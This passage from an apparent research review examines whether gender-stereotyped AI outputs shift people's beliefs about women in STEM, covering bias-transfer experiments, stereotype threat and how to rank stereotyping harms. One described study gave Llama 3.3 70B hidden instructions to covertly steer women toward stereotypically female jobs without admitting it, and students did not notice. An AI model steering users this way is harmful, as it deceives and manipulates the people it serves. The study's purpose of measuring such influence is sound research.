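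In the first experiment, on 169 psychology students, the assisted group misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures and the unassisted group 0.7. In the second, on 199 people, the assisted group's error rate on the 40/60 pictures fell from 35% to 18% when the recommendations were removed, but people who had never seen them got 5% wrong. The assisted group also gave the answer the AI favoured more often for pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In a third experiment, on 197 people, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards. Practising alone first did not protect people, and the error rate of those who did so rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was introduced.

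Vicente and Matute write that the influence is long-term, but the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one. The task also had nothing to do with gender. Participants had no earlier opinions about a made-up disease, whereas nearly everyone has met the idea that engineers are men, so they have less to learn from a chatbot. On the other hand, a story about a male engineer contains no mistake for a reader to catch, whereas participants could catch the AI's mistakes by counting the cells, and 58% of the assisted group in the second experiment said they had noticed some.

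*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same task. Telling people about possible errors reduced how much of the bias they picked up, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

### Pictures, news text and beliefs about jobs

The experiment in *Online images amplify gender bias* is closer to the gender-STEM stereotype. It had 423 American participants search Google. One group looked up occupations in science, technology and the arts and uploaded pictures of people in these jobs, another looked up the same occupations and uploaded descriptions from Google News, and a control group looked up things like apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1.

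The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than the control group's. The text group's ratings differed from the control group's by 0.001, which is effectively zero. The picture group also scored 0.11 higher than the control group on the gender-science IAT, and still scored significantly higher three days later. The researchers describe the IAT results as only suggestive.

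The seemingly reassuring result for text may not extend to chatbot stories, because a news item about an occupation can easily leave gender out, while a story usually gives its main character a name. Among participants whose upload showed a gender, the average strength of the ratings was 0.35 after text and 0.41 after pictures. Pictures therefore had a stronger effect even when both kinds of material were gendered, but the study does not show how a long run of gendered stories would affect readers.

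Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used a similar design to study beliefs about age. Among their 459 participants, those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an average age for workers in that job that was 5.5 years lower than the guess of those who uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so some of this gap may reflect their existing beliefs. In the control group, which saw no pictures of workers, people who considered a job mostly female guessed an average age about two years lower.

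In the same paper, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs under men's and women's names. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience. When it scored the CVs, it rated older men highest, though it rated young women above young men. The researchers did not show these CVs to their participants, so the paper reports an effect of pictures on people but does not test whether the model's text has a similar effect.

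Stereotyped pictures do not always strengthen a stereotype. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) had 1,881 people in three studies use a simulated image generator with prompts such as "a physicist", then measured how strongly they associated brilliance with men. People who saw stereotyped pictures made no stronger an association than people who saw only objects such as DVDs. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened the association, though fewer than 5% of participants preferred them. Perhaps participants had already seen so many male physicists that a few more made no difference. In that case, a stereotyped chatbot would add little to most adults' beliefs, while one that reversed the stereotype might weaken them. Children, who have seen fewer physicists of any kind, might react differently.

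### Writing with a biased assistant

Hossain and colleagues looked at what people wrote with text from a language model. They asked 123 university students each to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, either alone, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. In each group, the profiles were split as evenly as possible between women and men. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. The biased one was instructed to steer women towards stereotypically female jobs and men towards stereotypically male ones without admitting it.

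A program then labeled the sentences "agentic" (about achievement and independence) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). The stereotype score is the share of agentic sentences in plans for men minus the share in plans for women. The last column below counts a job as stereotypical if more than 60% of its US workers have the same gender as the person in the profile.

| Students' plans | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap | Stereotypical job |
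|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

With the biased assistant, 70% of the plans for women recommended a stereotypically female job, compared with 15% with the neutral one. No student in either AI group reported anything unusual about the suggestions.

The effect on job choices is clear, but Hossain and colleagues slightly overstate the effect on language. They report that the agentic gap was significantly larger in the biased group than among students who worked alone. The published means and standard deviations give a difference between those two gaps of 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.073 and a p-value of about 0.09. The biased group's gap does differ significantly from the neutral group's. They also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce people's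 own stereotyping. The gap did shrink with the neutral assistant, but mainly because the plans for men became less agentic. Job recommendations did not differ significantly between the neutral group and the group without AI.

Neither assistant was an ordinary chatbot, and even the neutral one had instructions to consider only experience and skills, so the study can't show how a chatbot with no special instructions about gender would affect students. An earlier experiment on German peer reviews, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found no transfer of bias to students, apparently because its assistant had no measurable bias. Career plans also don't necessarily reflect beliefs, since a student may accept a suggestion just to finish the task and give a friend quite different advice the next day.

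Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, went on to measure judgements and decisions. They had 672 people write evaluations of Jennifer and John, two applicants for a junior financial analyst job, while an assistant suggested short phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral, and those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypical ("supportive") or counter-stereotypical ("analytical").

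| Suggestions for Jennifer | Chose to hire Jennifer | John's recommended salary minus Jennifer's |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | $984 |
| Stereotypical | 39.7% | $671 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 44.6% | $356 |

Stereotypical suggestions made Jennifer seem warmer and friendlier. They also lowered her rating for technical skill, but this was one of eight traits and the p-value was 0.031, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hiring choices did not differ significantly, and her pay gap was smaller with stereotypical suggestions than with neutral ones.

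The salary gap was $356 with counter-stereotypical suggestions, down from $984. Liu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions eliminated the gap, because the remaining $356 was not statistically significant. But the $628 reduction may not be significant either, since its standard error is about $450, judging from the published test statistics. The suggestions also had a drawback, since fewer people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer.

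Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found stronger effects in four experiments with 782 people, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. They used GPT-3.5 to produce character descriptions with gendered traits. Stereotypical descriptions made people's first impressions more stereotyped than at baseline, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed the bias. A first impression of a stranger is probably easier to change than a decision about a candidate whose CV is on the screen.

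### A chatbot that says men are better at maths

The most direct tests of the gender-STEM stereotype use a chatbot that states it outright. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on 990 people, found that women were more inclined to believe that men outperform them in mathematics when the chatbot appeared to be typing its answer. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* narrows the finding. In its four experiments on 2,774 American adults, lifelike features made the claim more believable to politically conservative women, but not to liberal women or conservative men. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in two experiments with 2,065 people. The samples probably overlap, so these reports should not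 count as separate confirmations.

Comparing a humanlike chatbot with a plainer one that makes the same claim shows that presentation affects how far some women believe a stereotype, but not how much they would have believed it if the chatbot had never mentioned it. In the tests with explicit questions, current models also rarely made such claims.

### Which errors people mind

Most bias scores count every stereotyped output as equally bad. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked people which ones they mind. The researchers studied photo searches rather than text, particularly false matches, such as a search for "oven" that returns a picture of a woman and no oven.

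A survey asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically linked with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men, were judged stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them. Earlier research had treated a false match between men and keyboards as a stereotype, but none of the 15 people asked about keyboards agreed. Researchers who rely on their own intuition can therefore measure stereotypes that few people recognise.

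People also gave different reasons for calling a link harmful. Leaving aside answers that only repeated that it was a stereotype, 40% said that it tells people what they must not do, 26% that it tells them what they should do, and 13% that it implies a bad trait. In the first group, one participant said the link made others look down on a man who cooks dinner.

Wang and colleagues then separated two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is the bad feeling people report.

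To test for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues showed 600 people a page of search results containing errors that fitted a stereotype (ovens and women), broke it (ovens and men) or had nothing to do with one (bowls and women). Participants then answered questions about women and men, and tagged and captioned pictures, as online workers often do to create training data. The groups did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations on one measure, and a smaller chance after the correction. This result is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but Wang and colleagues suspect that any effects are too diffuse and slow for an experiment like this one to detect.

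Participants did report experiential harm. Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones, while men's ratings of the two did not differ significantly (0.18 points). A study of 300 people, with more objects and questions about feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, found a difference of 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men.

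The researchers got these ratings by asking people to judge particular kinds of error, which is more like reading a news report about a biased system than using one. A girl who gets a single story about a male engineer sees no pattern and may feel nothing. She might mind a great deal if she learned that the same chatbot had written 95 of its last 100 engineers as men. How much experiential harm a model does may therefore depend on whether people notice the pattern, which a published bias audit could bring to their attention.

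For things people wear, such as lipstick, participants in the larger study, especially men, were bothered more by errors that broke the stereotype than by errors that fitted it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reaction may come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that developers should give it less weight.

### Anxious teachers and anxious students

Teachers might pass on a negative attitude to mathematics to their pupils. Beilock and colleagues studied 17 female primary-school teachers and their pupils in 2010. *The Empathizing-Systemizing Theory, Social Abilities, and Mathematical Achievement in Children* recounts that the teachers' maths anxiety was unrelated to pupils' performance at the start of the school year. By the end, girls with more anxious teachers were more likely to believe that girls are worse at maths, and they had lower achievement.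 The same was not true of boys.

The timing suggests that the teachers affected the girls, but 17 teachers is a small sample, and anxious teachers may have differed in other ways, such as how well they taught. It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots. *A Framework for Studying the Heterogeneity of Risk Factors in Math Anxiety* suggests that girls identify with a female teacher as a role model. A chatbot has no gender, unless its designers give it a woman's name and voice. It also doesn't spend a year in front of a class, visibly anxious about math.

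There is better evidence that math anxiety matters for later choices. According to research cited in *The AMATUS Dataset*, higher anxiety predicts lower grades and less enrolment in STEM courses, regardless of ability. This does not prove that anxiety causes these outcomes, since students who have already decided against mathematics may come to dread it.

Women report more math anxiety than men. The review *Mathematics anxiety* finds that general anxiety and test anxiety usually don't explain the whole difference, although general anxiety did explain all of it in one study of first and second graders. The review suggests that a gap specific to math may develop later, through tests and criticism. If so, a tutoring chatbot's comments on a teenager's mistakes might matter more than the words it associates with "math".

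No experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot's negative words about mathematics make students more anxious. Researchers could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning students to a tutor that calls algebra hard and stressful or one that describes it neutrally, then comparing the two groups' anxiety and course choices a term later. Separate results for girls and boys would show whether subject-area bias adds to the gender gap or discourages everyone equally.

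### Stereotype threat

Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group, perhaps because worrying about it uses up attention. In an experiment by Spencer, Steele and Quinn, women did worse than men on a maths test only when the researchers had told them that the test usually showed gender differences. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* cites a meta-analysis of 47 laboratory studies that found an average drop of 0.22 standard deviations in women's maths scores, enough to take a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

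The average effect across published studies can be too high, because journals have tended to publish positive results over null ones. A registered report avoids this problem because the journal accepts the study plan before anyone knows the results. Flore and colleagues published one in 2018, on 2,064 Dutch high-school students. They found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' maths scores, either overall, among girls with high maths anxiety, or on harder questions. If about half the students were girls, an effect of 0.22 would have been roughly three times its standard error, so the experiment should have detected it. The result applies to Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14, and there could still be a smaller effect, or an effect in other settings.

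Stereotype threat is therefore a weak basis for claiming that chatbots lower girls' marks. Even under the original theory, the reminder of the stereotype has to be active during the test, and a story that a girl read last week is unlikely to meet that condition. A tutor that mentioned gender during an exercise would fit the theory better.

Beliefs could still affect what girls choose to study without affecting their marks. *Measuring Stereotype Threat at Math and Language Arts in Secondary School* cites studies that link stereotypical beliefs to girls' interest in STEM careers and to the number of maths courses they take. Liu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a role-model experiment, in which an hour with a woman scientist made girls in their last year of school 30% more likely to enrol in an advanced STEM course. That suggests a short experience can change a real decision, although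 meeting a scientist who answers questions is very different from reading a paragraph about an invented one.

### How much bias explains women's share of STEM

Even if chatbots strengthen stereotypes, the harm depends on how much stereotypes and discrimination contribute to the shortage of women in some STEM fields. Researchers disagree sharply about this, and both sides have supporting evidence from experiments that swap male and female names.

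In 2012, Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 science professors to assess an application for a laboratory manager job. The professors rated the applicant as less competent when the name was Jennifer rather than John, and offered her a starting salary of about $26,500 instead of $30,200. In 2015, Williams and Ceci asked professors to choose between highly qualified candidates for junior faculty posts, and the professors preferred women by about two to one. Part of the contrast may be because Moss-Racusin and colleagues made their applicant good but not outstanding, which left more room for a stereotype to influence the judgement.

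In 2023, Ceci, Kahn and Williams, who had disagreed about gender bias in academic science, reviewed the research on it together. They concluded that women had an advantage in hiring for tenure-track jobs and did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters. They also concluded that women faced bias in teaching ratings and, to a smaller extent than many people claim, in pay. These findings cover only people who reached the academic job market, so they exclude, for example, girls who gave up physics at 16.

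The dispute over the earlier choices is harder to settle. If women who could do engineering prefer other work, one side can call this a free choice, while the other can reply that girls form their preferences in a culture that presents engineering as male. Surveys of adults' preferences fit both accounts. The role-model experiment gives some support to the second, because a fixed preference would not have changed in an hour, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from stereotypes. A chatbot's effect depends on how much of that share new text could still change, which nobody seems to have estimated.

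### Can a portrayal be wrong if nobody is affected?

Blodgett et al. and Corvi et al. count stereotyping as a harm even when nobody has measured an effect on readers. They reject the assumption, made so far in this section, that harm means a change in someone's life.

Suppose a man tells his colleagues that women are bad at mathematics. Nobody believes him, no woman hears about it, and it changes no decisions in the office. Many people would still say that he wronged the women he works with by denying them the respect they are owed. Similarly, reading someone's diary can be wrong even if the owner never finds out. On this view, a stereotyped output is still objectionable if an experiment finds that it doesn't change readers' beliefs, because the objection is to the disrespect.

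The experiential harm that Wang and colleagues measured doesn't prove this argument, because feeling demeaned is an effect on a person. Someone who thinks stereotyping is wrong in itself must think so even when every woman asked says she doesn't mind.

The argument is harder to apply to a language model than to the man in the office, because he made a general claim about women and a story about one male engineer does not. Women are left out only in the pattern across thousands of stories, which no single reader sees. A defender of the argument could reply that the developer is responsible for the pattern because it tested the model and released it anyway. That reply is strongest when the developer knew about the pattern and could easily have changed it.

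Critics can also object that the argument gives no way to rank harms by severity. Suppose a developer finds that its tutor tells girls they are bad at algebra, and that its stories make most engineers men and most bears male. If each is harmful simply because it is a stereotype, the developer has no reason to fix the tutor first. The developer could rank the three by their effects, but the argument excludes effects.

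One way to judge harm is to rank outputs by their content. An output that tells a girl she can't do algebra addresses her directly and denies her an ability, while one that makes a bear character male does neither. The reasons participants gave Wang and colleagues also support ranking by content, since a rule about what people must not do seems worse than a description of what they often do. But the ranking depends on moral judgement, and people will disagree about cases in the middle, such as a chatbot that praises every female engineer for her empathy.

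Another answer is to let the people concerned do the ranking, using ratings like those Wang and colleagues collected. But given the lipstick result, developers who simply added up the ratings would work hardest to keep lipstick off pictures of men. Wang and colleagues avoid this by discounting reactions they attribute to prejudice, so they too need a moral judgement before they can use the ratings.
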